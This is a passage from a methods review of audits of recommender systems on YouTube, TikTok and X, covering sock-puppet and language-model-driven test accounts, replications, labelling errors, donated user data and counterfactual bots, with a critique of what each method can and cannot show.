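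This is a striking finding about what YouTube recommended to the accounts. But Escher and colleagues also conclude that the recommendations "reinforce Kyrgyz children's offline uptake of colonial language ideologies". The sock-puppet accounts could not show that, so any support has to come from the team's earlier fieldwork with families in Bishkek and from parents, who say their children watch mostly Russian videos and imitate the language they hear. These observations are evidence about real children, but without a comparison group they cannot separate YouTube's influence from that of school, television or friends.

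### Accounts that react by rule

In October 2023, Australians voted on whether to add an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice, to their constitution. Reset.Tech Australia's *How do platforms' recommender systems promote political content?* (2023) describes an audit with four accounts on TikTok and two on X. Reset.Tech Australia is a policy and research organisation that argues for giving outside researchers more access to platform data, and it had no ties to either referendum campaign. Its researchers first used neutral news coverage to establish each account's interest in the referendum. They then used half of the accounts to favour "Yes" content and half to favour "No" content, watching each matching video twice on TikTok or liking each matching post on X.

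The researchers judged that five of the six accounts fell into a filter bubble. On TikTok, one "Yes" account began to receive more and more "Yes" videos about 50 videos after the neutral stage, and the researchers stopped it at 200. The other "Yes" account had still not done so when they stopped it at 400. Both "No" accounts began to receive more and more "No" videos at around 250 videos. Before that, the researchers had twice shown them neutral referendum videos again because their feeds had strayed to subjects such as celebrities.

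The report gives no numerical threshold for a bubble, and the researchers ended runs once they thought they saw one. They therefore counted accounts that might later have drifted out, as the "No" account on X did for about 100 posts before returning to its bubble. The audit does support the smaller claim that a feed on either platform can become noticeably one-sided within a few hundred items when the user favors one side.

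On its summary page, Reset.Tech Australia writes that recommenders "could play a role in dividing Australian political discourse". In the conclusion, it says that the study makes no claims about effects on users' political perspectives and that the systems may simply be working as designed. The conclusion fits the evidence better. The word "could" keeps the summary from being false, but a reader who stops there will come away with the idea that recommenders divide political discourse and miss the disclaimer.

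*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses software that learns for itself which actions steer the feed most effectively. The auditor picks a topic and a tone, such as sad videos about mental health. The program tries liking, watching, skipping and other actions, and earns a higher reward the closer the next video comes to the target. On TikTok, it obtained twice as much negative mental-health content as a control run. This again measures what the platform serves, here to an account that seeks out such material as efficiently as it can. A regulator may well want to know how easily such an account succeeds, but the result doesn't show how many teenagers use TikTok that way.

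### Accounts run by a language model

Morosini and colleagues ran accounts on X that had no target to pursue. Each account acted out one of 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning. The personas combine demographic traits drawn from US census data with a political outlook from the Pew Research Center's nine-part classification. One is a Hispanic man from Nevada, aged 30 to 49, who finished high school and belongs to Pew's "Faith and Flag Conservatives".

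Before the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o read each persona and chose which of X's suggested accounts to follow. From 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on election day, the accounts browsed in ten-minute sessions, up to eight times a day. For every post, the software sent GPT-4o the persona and the post's text, author, and like, repost and reply counts. The model repeated the post, explained its reaction and chose an action, which the software carried out on X. GPT-4o was instructed to respond to, rather than ignore, at least one in every five posts, but it judged each post separately and had no memory of its earlier choices.

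The resulting behaviour was more varied than a script's but still strange. The accounts opened the replies to 57% of posts, ignored 37% and liked about 6%. In 243,259 decisions they followed only 13 authors. Few people are likely to open replies that often and follow authors that rarely. The experiment was also smaller than its headline figure of 1,120 accounts. The team planned that many, but because of failures in X's verification process only 826 went into operation, for an average of about 13 days each.

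Half of the sessions used the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects and ranks. The other half used the "Following" feed, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first. For each type of content, the team calculated an amplification ratio:

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

For example, 38% of posts in the Following feed were political, so amplification of 14.2% means that about 43.4% of posts in the For You feed were political. In the table, an asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

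| Type of post | Share in Following | Amplification, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Toxic posts show the largest relative amplification, but their share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, while the share of political posts rose by more than five. The algorithm gave both left- and right-leaning personas more right-leaning posts, by almost the same proportion, and gave right-leaning personas fewer left-leaning ones. If X were only matching content to each user's taste, left-leaning personas should not have received so many extra right-leaning posts. The For You feed also includes posts from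 accounts the user doesn't follow, so the amplification ratio measures the whole difference between the feeds rather than the effect of ranking alone.

The other half of the study estimates Δ, the effect of changing an account's profile while its behaviour stays the same. The team altered the stated birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of the IP address, then measured how much the gap between the two feeds changed. Averaged over all personas, these changes had almost no effect. Of 18 estimates, covering three signals and six types of content, two were significant at the 5% level. An older age raised the gap for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered it for polarizing posts by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

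An average near zero can mean that a signal has no effect, or that its effects cancel out. If an older profile received three points more political content with one persona and three points less with another, the average would be zero even though X had responded both times, so the researchers estimated the effects separately for each persona. Of the 252 estimates, 26 passed the 5% threshold, about twice as many as chance alone would produce. For all six types of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. X therefore seems to respond to age, gender or location, but in different directions for different kinds of user.

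The study cannot reliably show which personas receive which treatment, because it had only about 15 accounts for each combination of persona and profile. Morosini and colleagues call this part exploratory. They also note that GPT-4o, which has no lived experience, may react to posts in biased ways. These biases cancel in the comparison of profiles but not in the comparison of the two feeds, because the model's reactions help train the feeds and can raise or lower the amplification figures. The accounts were also new, and the study ran in the weeks after a presidential election, an unusually political time.

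The team logged more than 200,000 "exposures", counting a post as one if it appeared on an account's screen. No real user saw those posts through these accounts, so the log again records what the recommender served. Morosini and colleagues go further in places, writing that left-leaning users are disproportionately exposed to toxic content and that this kind of auditing is necessary to characterize "what users actually experience". Someone who has used X for ten years, follows 800 accounts and rarely opens replies may experience something quite different. The team does not claim to have measured a change in anyone's beliefs.

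Other audits of X make a rightward tilt in the posts it shows more credible. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that used 120 accounts during the 2024 election and found that right-leaning authors gained most among posts from outside the accounts' own networks. Another audit found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors.

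Factors other than politics itself may explain the advantage. Efstratiou and colleagues analysed the feeds of real Twitter users from February 2023 and found the same advantage for right-leaning authors. It disappeared once they accounted for verification status, attention from the platform's owner, Elon Musk, and posting style, including how agitating the posts were. These are correlations from almost two years before the election, and the algorithm may have changed since. But if the explanation still holds, an algorithm that rewards agitation would produce much the same log as one that favours the right, and auditors could not distinguish them by counting left- and right-leaning posts.

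## Why audits of the same platform disagree

In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a TikTok test account that watched videos with tags such as "sad" or "depression" twice and all others once. After 224 videos, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about depression. *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment that November, which found two depression videos in roughly 1,100. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, bots programmed to show interest in gaming, food or both received matching videos 52% to 67% of the time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports a match rate of about 36% for accounts with a broad list of everyday interests.

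These researchers asked nearly the same question about the same feed. TikTok changed over those years, which may explain part of the difference in their results. But the auditors also made different choices about how their accounts behaved and what counted as a match. Those choices can change what an audit finds in the feed, even before anyone studies what users believe.

### Where a puppet starts and how far it goes

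Chandio and colleagues tested several of these choices on YouTube. They trained each puppet on 32 videos, either obscure ones from fringe forums or popular ones on the same subjects. The puppet then opened a "seed" video, also obscure or popular, and followed recommendations for ten steps. They also varied whether the puppet was logged in, how much of each training video it watched, whether it clicked links or loaded their addresses directly, and whether it followed the top or bottom recommendation.

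The seed mattered most at the start. Replacing an obscure seed with a popular one raised the average view count of recommended videos by 1.5 million for puppets trained on popular videos and by 2.9 million for those trained on obscure ones, beyond the variation between identical puppets. Changing all 32 training videos had a smaller effect, of 0.8 or 1.8 million views depending on the seed. YouTube seemed to give the latest video far more weight than the earlier ones.

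How far auditors followed the recommendations mattered even more. Recommendations next to the seed video averaged 13.7 million views, while those ten steps later averaged 6.0 million and came from a less varied set of channels. Auditors could therefore conclude that YouTube favours popular videos if they stop after one step, or that it leads people towards obscure ones if they continue for ten.

Chandio and colleagues found no significant effect of logging in, watch time or clicking, and suggest that auditors can save money on all three. That advice rests on only four puppet runs per setting in each comparison. For puppets that watched half of each video rather than a quarter, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5 million fewer views to 1.5 million more, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as that of the training videos. They also report no significant difference between following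 the top and bottom recommendations, although their table shows a small one in the videos' topics.

The team suspects that two earlier audits disagreed about whether YouTube leans left or right because they used different seeds, watch times and ways of maintaining accounts. In the team's experiments, the seed affected the results but watch time did not, so the seed is a more likely explanation than watch time. But the team did not test the explanation directly by rerunning either audit with the other's settings.

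How accounts are prepared can matter just as much on TikTok. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts. Some began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on a divisive subject such as US politics. Cooking soon dominated their feeds, and watching another 25 videos on the divisive subject barely changed that. Other accounts began with political videos alone. They also watched any cooking videos TikTok recommended, but political videos outnumbered cooking videos for all 15 days. Whether TikTok appears to favour politics can therefore depend on whether the accounts watched 25 cooking videos at the start.

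### Repeating earlier audits of TikTok

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two audits of what personalizes a TikTok feed, and borrowed some measurements from a third. The work took five months and about nine person-months. One audit's published code was incomplete, and the link to another's no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch certain videos. One set of accounts had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok's web pages had changed since the original audits and changed again during the replication. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream, so the team had to rewrite the software and decide how to handle both.

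The original audits found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching mattered most. They also found that watching a video four times had a strong effect, whereas the earlier work suggested that watching more than 75% of a video added little.

TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but there are other explanations. In one earlier setup, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for a smaller share of their length than other videos. In the replication, the researchers used European data-protection law to request their accounts' records from TikTok. The watch histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for non-automated accounts that used only the website. If the recommender never received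 these signals, the comparison cannot show how much they matter.

The choice of metric also reversed some results. Under one metric, a fall in the popularity of recommended videos indicates personalization, because a tailored feed should contain more niche material. By this metric, liking videos and following creators personalized the feed, but watching videos for longer did not. Popularity fell by 67% among accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, compared with 18% for their controls. It fell by only 2% among accounts that watched random videos for longer, compared with 38% for their controls.

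On the other metric, which compares hashtags, watching was the only action that made an account's feed less similar to its control's, while random liking made the two feeds more similar. Watching changed the similarity by only one or two percentage points, which is weak evidence for ranking it first.

Even two versions of the hashtag metric gave different impressions of how much feeds varied between countries. The strict version measures the share of hashtags that two videos have in common, and the lenient one counts any match, including "cat" within "cutecat". On the strict version, the feeds of accounts in most other countries were about a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to one another. On the lenient version, they were about 65% similar to American feeds, compared with 80–90% among American feeds.

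A small change in behaviour also mattered. Accounts that liked random videos received a wider mix of topics. Accounts that liked only videos matching a set of interests received fewer matching videos at first, then many more after about 1,000 videos. An auditor who stopped at 500 videos would have concluded that liking matching videos leads to fewer of them.

### Testing audits on a simulated platform

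On a real platform, nobody outside the company knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell which audit came closest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, built a simulated version of Twitter whose ranking rule they knew. Volunteers had installed a browser add-on that recorded their likes and retweets, as well as 16.7 million appearances of tweets on their screens. The researchers trained a model on these records to predict how likely a user was to like or retweet a tweet. They then simulated 15 days of timelines for 6,363 real French accounts, ranking tweets either by predicted engagement or by date, with the newest first.

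The researchers could calculate the difference between the two timelines for the whole simulated population and compare it with what an auditor would find using less realistic accounts. One measure of the difference was the median age of the tweets.

| Simulated accounts | Newest-first timeline | Engagement timeline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
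| Following realistic numbers of accounts | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Reading 10 tweets per session | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Reading 50 tweets per session | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

An auditor whose puppets follow too few accounts underestimates the algorithm's effect, because the algorithm has fewer tweets to choose from and the newest-first timeline runs out of fresh ones. (One sentence in the article states the reverse, but its figures and discussion support this direction.) About three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, whereas the puppets in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60. Sessions that are too short exaggerate the effect. In sessions of ten tweets, the engagement timeline had 40% less author variety than the newest-first one, compared with 30% in sessions of realistic length.

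Audits can also disagree because they group users or count tweets differently. Across all simulated users, the engagement timeline showed 70% more tweets from far-right members of parliament than the newest-first timeline. This resembles an earlier finding by Twitter's researchers that the platform amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. But when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split users by political leaning, the algorithm mostly favoured politicians who shared each user's views. Among far-left users, tweets from one far-left party appeared 34% more often in the engagement timeline, yet 10% fewer users saw at least one of them, so an auditor could accurately report either amplification or suppression depending on the measure.

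The simulation leaves out the feedback loop, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and most of the signals that Twitter used, so its exact figures don't apply to X. The direction of the errors is more likely to apply there too, because any algorithm can reorder a short list less than a long one.

### Errors in labelling

How researchers label content can change an audit's result even when the feed stays the same, though none of the YouTube experiments varied this. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* used a language model to decide whether each TikTok video was about cooking. The model found 79% of the cooking videos that human raters had identified, and about 97% of its cooking labels were correct. In one account's feed, it counted 89 cooking videos out of 200. If the error rates were the same there, the true number would be about 89 × 0.966 ÷ 0.791, or 109, which raises the share from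 44.5% to 54%. The account also skipped the cooking videos that the model missed. Since skipping signals a lack of interest, the errors probably affected later recommendations too.

Labelling errors tend to shrink a measured difference when they affect both sides equally, but can create one when they don't. Suppose a feed contains 100 videos from each of two parties, and the labeller recognizes 90 from one and 70 from the other. The log will contain a skew even though the feed is balanced. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) warns that automatic labels are less reliable for content in languages other than English and from the Global South.

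Software errors in matching venue names distorted a result in *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars. At first, a venue's presence with a third-party data provider seemed to raise its odds of a recommendation by 70% (an odds ratio of 1.70). After the researchers corrected the errors, the odds ratio fell to 0.84, which was not significantly different from no effect. The underlying data were the same, but the errors had been more common for venues with no presence there.

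Pecher and colleagues report that their model identified the political or scientific stance of videos with 90% to 100% accuracy, depending on the topic. They tested it on only 50 videos per topic, found through searches, and acknowledge that they may have passed over less clear-cut ones. The model could be less accurate on videos in a real feed.

### Differences between identical accounts

Two accounts with the same profile and behaviour still receive different videos. Mosnar and colleagues ran such a pair and found that the two feeds were only 10% similar on the strict hashtag metric, compared with 35% in the earlier audit. If an auditor then found that a 20-year-old's feed and a 50-year-old's were 9% similar, nearly all of the difference would also have appeared between two 20-year-olds, so the result would not show that TikTok treats the age groups very differently.

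A control pair consists of two accounts that the auditor treats identically in order to measure this ordinary variation. Chandio and colleagues estimated each effect as

effect = average difference between groups − average difference within groups

The researchers ran both groups of puppets within seconds of one another and from the same location, so that new uploads or regional differences would affect them alike.

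Cloned accounts, which share a viewing history, are a closer match. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, the researchers made four clones of one account and retrieved the next 200 videos for each without registering a view. The clones and the original received similar shares of cooking videos, far higher than the shares for three accounts with no history. Later experiments still gave varying results, even with identical histories. The researchers ran 15 comparisons of two ways to get rid of unwanted videos, skipping them or pressing "Not Interested". The button worked better in ten runs and there was no significant difference in the other five, so a single run would have had a one-in-three chance of missing the button's advantage.

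Recording more videos from the same few accounts adds little, as with the ads in Tschantz and colleagues' experiments. With N videos in total, m videos per account and an average correlation ρ between videos in the same feed, the effective sample size is

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With four accounts, 1,000 videos per account, and a correlation of only 0.05 between videos from the same account, the 4,000 videos carry about as much information as 79 independent ones.

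Pecher and colleagues used four accounts to test whether TikTok favours one side when a user watches both left- and right-leaning political videos. They report that left-leaning videos were more common, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²². But if each account contributes one count for each side, their test cannot give a p-value below about 0.03. They must therefore have treated repeated measurements of the same accounts as independent, which greatly overstates the certainty of the result.

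### Detected bots and outdated results

Platforms try to detect automated accounts, and auditors may not know when their bots have been detected. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' bots towards the end of data collection and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to abandon the audit there. The team suspects that its proxy servers caused the bans, because some were not in the country where the bot was supposed to be. Most of the later bans were of accounts that had only watched videos, so TikTok may have treated some experimental groups differently from others.

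Pecher and colleagues, from the same institute, lost no accounts in their later audit. That is reassuring, but a platform can also treat an account differently without closing it. Aarne created accounts by hand and varied the timing of key presses to make the puppets seem human. The puppets still shared a few internet addresses and had almost identical browsers, so TikTok may have taken them for one person.

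Even a sound result can become outdated. Aarne believes that TikTok reduced personalization in response to the *Wall Street Journal* report. The timing fits, since TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid showing long runs of similar videos, including ones about sadness. However, the attempt to repeat the *Journal*'s experiment was a single session without logging in, because TikTok required an American phone number. Aarne's logged-in accounts in Finland also saw little personalization, but they often watched for hours at a time, and TikTok may limit how many videos on one topic it shows in a session. Later audits again found strong personalization, so TikTok may have weakened it only for a while, or Aarne's puppets may never have triggered it.

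Timing may also help explain why Pecher and colleagues' four accounts received mostly left-leaning videos in January 2026, when Ibrahim and colleagues had found a Republican skew before the 2024 election. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may have made left-leaning videos more popular. The methods also differed, since one team used TikTok's website and liked and bookmarked videos, while the other used phones and only watched. Both results could be correct for their time and setup, but neither shows what TikTok favours in general.

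### What the proposed repairs would fix

Control pairs and clones strengthen claims about what a platform serves, because they separate the effect of a signal or action from ordinary variation. They work best in large numbers. Morosini and colleagues, for example, planned to use 80 accounts per persona.

Researchers can also register a plan for measuring what a platform serves. They commit to their hypotheses, metrics and analysis before collecting the data, so they cannot pick whichever metric gives the most striking result. They can also run a multiverse analysis, which reports the results for every reasonable combination of choices. Neither practice would have caught the name-matching error in the restaurant audit, which had a registered plan. Auditors have to check labels against human judgments separately, preferably on videos from the feeds they are studying.

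Repeating an audit shows how long its findings about what the platform serves remain true. Mosnar and colleagues want auditors to publish their code and the recommendations they collected, so that others can tell a change in the algorithm from a change in the available videos. Aarne doubts that outsiders can keep repeating audits across many countries and kinds of user, and argues that auditors need access to companies' internal data.

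A sock-puppet audit should better reflect what people see if its settings, such as session length, match real use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti published their volunteers' session lengths for other auditors to use. The median was 30 tweets per session on a desktop computer. Even with realistic settings, an audit does not measure whether people take up or believe what they see.

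## Audits built on the records of real users

Records of real users can show exposure and uptake, which sock-puppet logs do not capture. They show how many people a kind of content reaches, how unevenly viewing is spread among them, and which recommendations they follow. Researchers collect these records in several ways, and each method misses something different.

A browsing panel is a group of people who let a research company log the web addresses they visit. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used an American panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen. Between 2016 and 2019, 309,813 of its members opened a YouTube page on a desktop computer. Far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, but viewers did not drift towards more extreme videos within a session. Web addresses show which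 videos people opened, but not which ones YouTube recommended.

A browser extension can save a copy of each page a user visits, including the recommendations the user ignored, but it misses what people watch in a phone app. Data donation can cover phones too. Users ask a platform for their own records, as privacy law in Europe and Australia allows, and pass the file to researchers. In an Australian study, *Self-Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, TikTok took 2 to 14 days to supply each file. Each file listed the videos delivered to a participant's feed and when each was delivered, and the researchers matched this list to the participant's survey answers.

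Browser extensions and data donation both depend on volunteers, who may not resemble other users. Recruitment is also slow. *Auditing the audits* reports 2,258 installations of its Twitter add-on over more than a year, but only 739 active Twitter users.

### Who watches extreme channels on YouTube

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, combined a browser extension with a survey. The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,000 Americans, and 1,181 of them installed the extension, which recorded their browsing for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. The team used lists from academics, journalists and anti-extremism groups to identify 290 extremist channels and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized.

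In the sample, 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. Most of these viewers watched very little. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. In this sample, 0.6% is about seven people. That is enough to show that viewing is highly concentrated, but not to say much about what heavy viewers have in common.

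The team also applied four conditions, one after another, to count "rabbit holes", in which a recommendation leads someone to more extreme material than they were already watching.

| Condition added at each stage | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type | 0.07% | 5.4% |
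| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel in a way that met all four conditions. About half of the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example from a link on another social network.

Chen and colleagues call their rabbit-hole figures a lower bound. Some viewers may have found these channels through YouTube's recommendations before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce borderline content. The last two conditions exclude any of those viewers who subscribed. The people who installed the extension were also less Republican than the survey sample they came from (20% against 31%, after weighting), which matters because most of the listed channels are on the far right.

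Counting clicks can also exaggerate a recommender's influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon to buy winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. In a simple count, that click is attributed to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, some of the YouTube viewers who followed a recommendation to an alternative channel might have found it without one. Records of exposure and uptake, however detailed, don't show what users would have done without the recommendation.

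### Donated histories from TikTok

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues studied how much of a real TikTok feed is personalized. They used records that 347 users had donated for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023). Together, these users had viewed 4.9 million different videos. The team analysed the first 1,000 recommendations for each of the 220 users who had received at least that many.

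TikTok doesn't tell users which videos it has personalized, so the team inferred this from connections within each feed. They labelled a video as "exploiting" the user's interests if it met any of seven criteria, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked. All other videos counted as exploration, in which TikTok tests whether the user might enjoy something new.

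This method classified slightly more than half of the videos in real feeds as exploiting the user's interests. But some videos share hashtags by chance, and 20% still met the criteria when the researchers shuffled videos between users. They therefore estimate that TikTok personalizes between 30% and 50% of recommendations.

The team also ran five bots, which watched, skipped, liked and followed at random according to fixed probabilities. In their feeds, 31% of videos met the criteria. That is 11 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance, while the figure for real users was more than 30 points above it. An auditor who relied on these bots would have greatly underestimated how personalized real feeds are. A puppet that consistently pursued one interest might have come closer, since a bot that acts at random gives the recommender no interests to learn.

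Vombatkere and colleagues then compared the quarter of users with the most personalized feeds to the quarter with the least. Users with the most personalized feeds liked 14% of the videos they received, compared with 3% for those with the least, and 30% of the videos they received came from creators they followed, compared with 2%. The team concludes that liking and following drive personalization more than watching does, but Mosnar and colleagues later used bots and found that watching mattered most.

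Donated records are weak evidence on this point because the comparison is partly circular. Someone who likes many videos will be shown more videos that share a hashtag with one they recently liked, even if TikTok ignores likes. Vombatkere and colleagues acknowledge that these actions influence their measure and that they expected the groups to differ. Real users' behaviour is also related to signals such as age, as Morosini and colleagues point out, so donated records mix the platform's responses to behaviour with its responses to those signals.

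### Bots that replay a real user's history

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined sock puppets, whose behaviour researchers control, with panel data on what real people do. One aim was to avoid training bots on more extreme content than any real person watches. The paper found this fault in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), an audit that used 100,000 sock puppets.

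The researchers started with 87,988 members of Nielsen's desktop panel, whose browsing the company had recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers cut their records into histories of 120 consecutive videos and grouped the histories by the politics of the first 60. Because they used only the first half, they did not select people based on what they watched later.

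They then chose 125 "focal users", 32 with centrist histories and 93 with far-right ones. They deliberately over-represented far-right histories, because these made up only about 1% of the sample. Of the 93, 17 showed very heavy far-right viewing. Each "user" is one history, and the far-right histories came from a pool of only 90 people, so some people must have supplied more than one.

For each focal user, the experiment had two phases:

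1. **Learning.** Four bots, each logged in to a Google account with a cleared watch history, watched the same 60 videos from the user's record. This gave YouTube the same evidence about all four.
2. **Observation.** One bot, the control, watched the next 60 videos in the user's record. Another always chose the top recommendation in the sidebar beside the current video. A third picked at random from the first 30 sidebar recommendations, and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

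The researchers planned three runs for each focal user because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts. They completed an average of 2.61 runs per user, which produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

Every video received the partisan score of its channel. The scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Positive scores lean right, and those above 0.16 count as far right. The researchers defined the user's preference as the control bot's score minus that of a bot following recommendations:

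preference = y(control) − y(algorithm)

If the control bot's videos averaged 0.12 and those of the bot following the top recommendation averaged 0.06, the user's preference would be the difference, 0.06. A positive number means the real user's record was further to the right than the videos the bot reached by following recommendations.

For centrist users, the differences were small. For far-right users, all three bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control's, and the gap widened as the focal user's far-right viewing increased. The gap did not change significantly as the bots moved through the 60 videos. Results were similar for far-left users, and for heavy far-right viewers when the bots also subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels.

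A regression relating the size of the gap to what the user had watched gave constants of 0.029 for the top recommendation, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. The researchers take these positive constants as confirmation that recommendations moderate viewing. But as they write the equation, the constant describes someone who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the learning phase, which is not the kind of user they were studying. The direct comparison between types of user is better evidence.

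The earlier panel study found that people who watched several far-right videos close together went on to watch more partisan content, but it could not show whether YouTube had encouraged them. The bot experiment helped answer this question. The gap between real users and bots grew after such bursts, with the users watching more partisan content than a bot would have found by following recommendations after the same burst.

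### How quickly YouTube forgets

In another experiment, bots replayed 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to the history of a centrist user. Within roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's. The average score of the homepage also became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as quickly, but the homepage took longer.

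This result supports a causal claim about what YouTube shows. It compares YouTube's responses to two known sequences of videos, so it doesn't matter why the original user watched them. The result is harder to apply to people because the bots stopped watching far-right videos all at once, whereas a person may lose interest gradually and still click on one when it appears on the homepage.

### Is the gap really a preference?

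Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that following YouTube's recommendations gives users a more moderate experience than following their own "exogenous preferences", meaning preferences that come from outside the system. In the Annenberg School for Communication's statement *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi describes the gap as an "intrinsic preference" relative to what the algorithm recommends.

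The control bot, however, replays what someone watched on YouTube. That person had seen recommendations before the recorded history began, and probably followed some during the 60 videos used for the comparison. Those choices may have shaped their tastes as well as their next recommendations. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, this feedback narrowed what individuals consumed. A recorded history therefore reflects both what the person wanted and what the platform offered.

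Suppose again, using invented figures, that the control bot's videos average 0.12 and the recommendation-following bot's average 0.06. On a version of YouTube without recommendations, the same person might have searched for videos averaging 0.04, in which case the recommender moved their viewing 0.08 to the right. If they would have searched for videos averaging 0.15, it moved their viewing 0.03 to the left. The bots' results, and the estimated preference of 0.06, are the same in both cases.

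The experiment compares what a person actually consumed through recommendations, searches, subscriptions and outside links with what they would have consumed by following only recommendations. It does not estimate what they would have consumed without the recommender. Giving all four bots the same history ensures that they start out equal, but it cannot remove the recommender's earlier influence from that history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that preferences and platform design influence each other, but they do not list this problem among their limitations.

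The objection does not undermine the narrower finding that someone with a far-right history who began to accept whatever YouTube recommended would, on average, watch videos that are less partisan than those in the record. This is evidence against the idea that the recommender leads even passive viewers towards extreme videos, at least for desktop users after 2019.

### Bots that click on anything

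In an interview with Tech Policy Press, *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*, Horta Ribeiro criticized an earlier audit because it did not use real histories and because its simulated users blindly followed recommendations. The counterfactual bots do use real histories, but after the 60th video they also follow recommendations blindly, which few people do.

In this experiment, the researchers made the bots follow recommendations blindly to see what the algorithm would do without the user's choices. But recommendations can be moderate on average and still include many extreme videos for someone who wants them. Suppose that 6 of 30 sidebar recommendations are far-right videos with a score of 0.20 and the other 24 have a score of zero. A bot choosing at random averages 0.04, while a viewer who always chooses a far-right video averages 0.20. Under the formula,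 the difference of 0.16 counts as the viewer's preference, even though the recommender supplied every video.

Chen and colleagues found that real viewers choose selectively. While participants were watching extremist channels, 54.3% of the recommendations they saw were for alternative or extremist videos, but these made up 73.8% of the recommendations they followed. Each choice then affects the next list of recommendations. Researchers could test how much these choices matter by using another bot that chooses among live recommendations as the focal user would have, but they would need a reliable model of that person's choices.

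### Speed, phones and channel scores

The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. They watched each video for half as long as the real user had, up to a maximum of 10 minutes, and halved the pauses between videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt this changed YouTube's reactions much, but say they cannot rule it out. The forgetting result seems the most likely to be affected. If YouTube gives less weight to a video as the weeks pass, a count of 30 videos, based on bots that watched them in quick succession, may not apply to someone who takes a month to watch that many.

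The panel covered only desktop computers, and the researchers accept that people could watch differently on phones. If someone followed political channels at a desk but let recommendations play on a phone, the recorded history would understate how much that person relied on the recommender. The bots ran in early 2023, some time after the real users had watched the videos, though the researchers know of no major change to YouTube's recommender in between. They repeated each experiment to allow for random variation.

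The partisan scores are another source of error, because every video from a channel has the same score even if one is about an election and another is about fishing. About 20% of the videos had no score. The researchers left these out of the main analysis and repeated it with estimated scores as a check.

### A realistic user without beliefs

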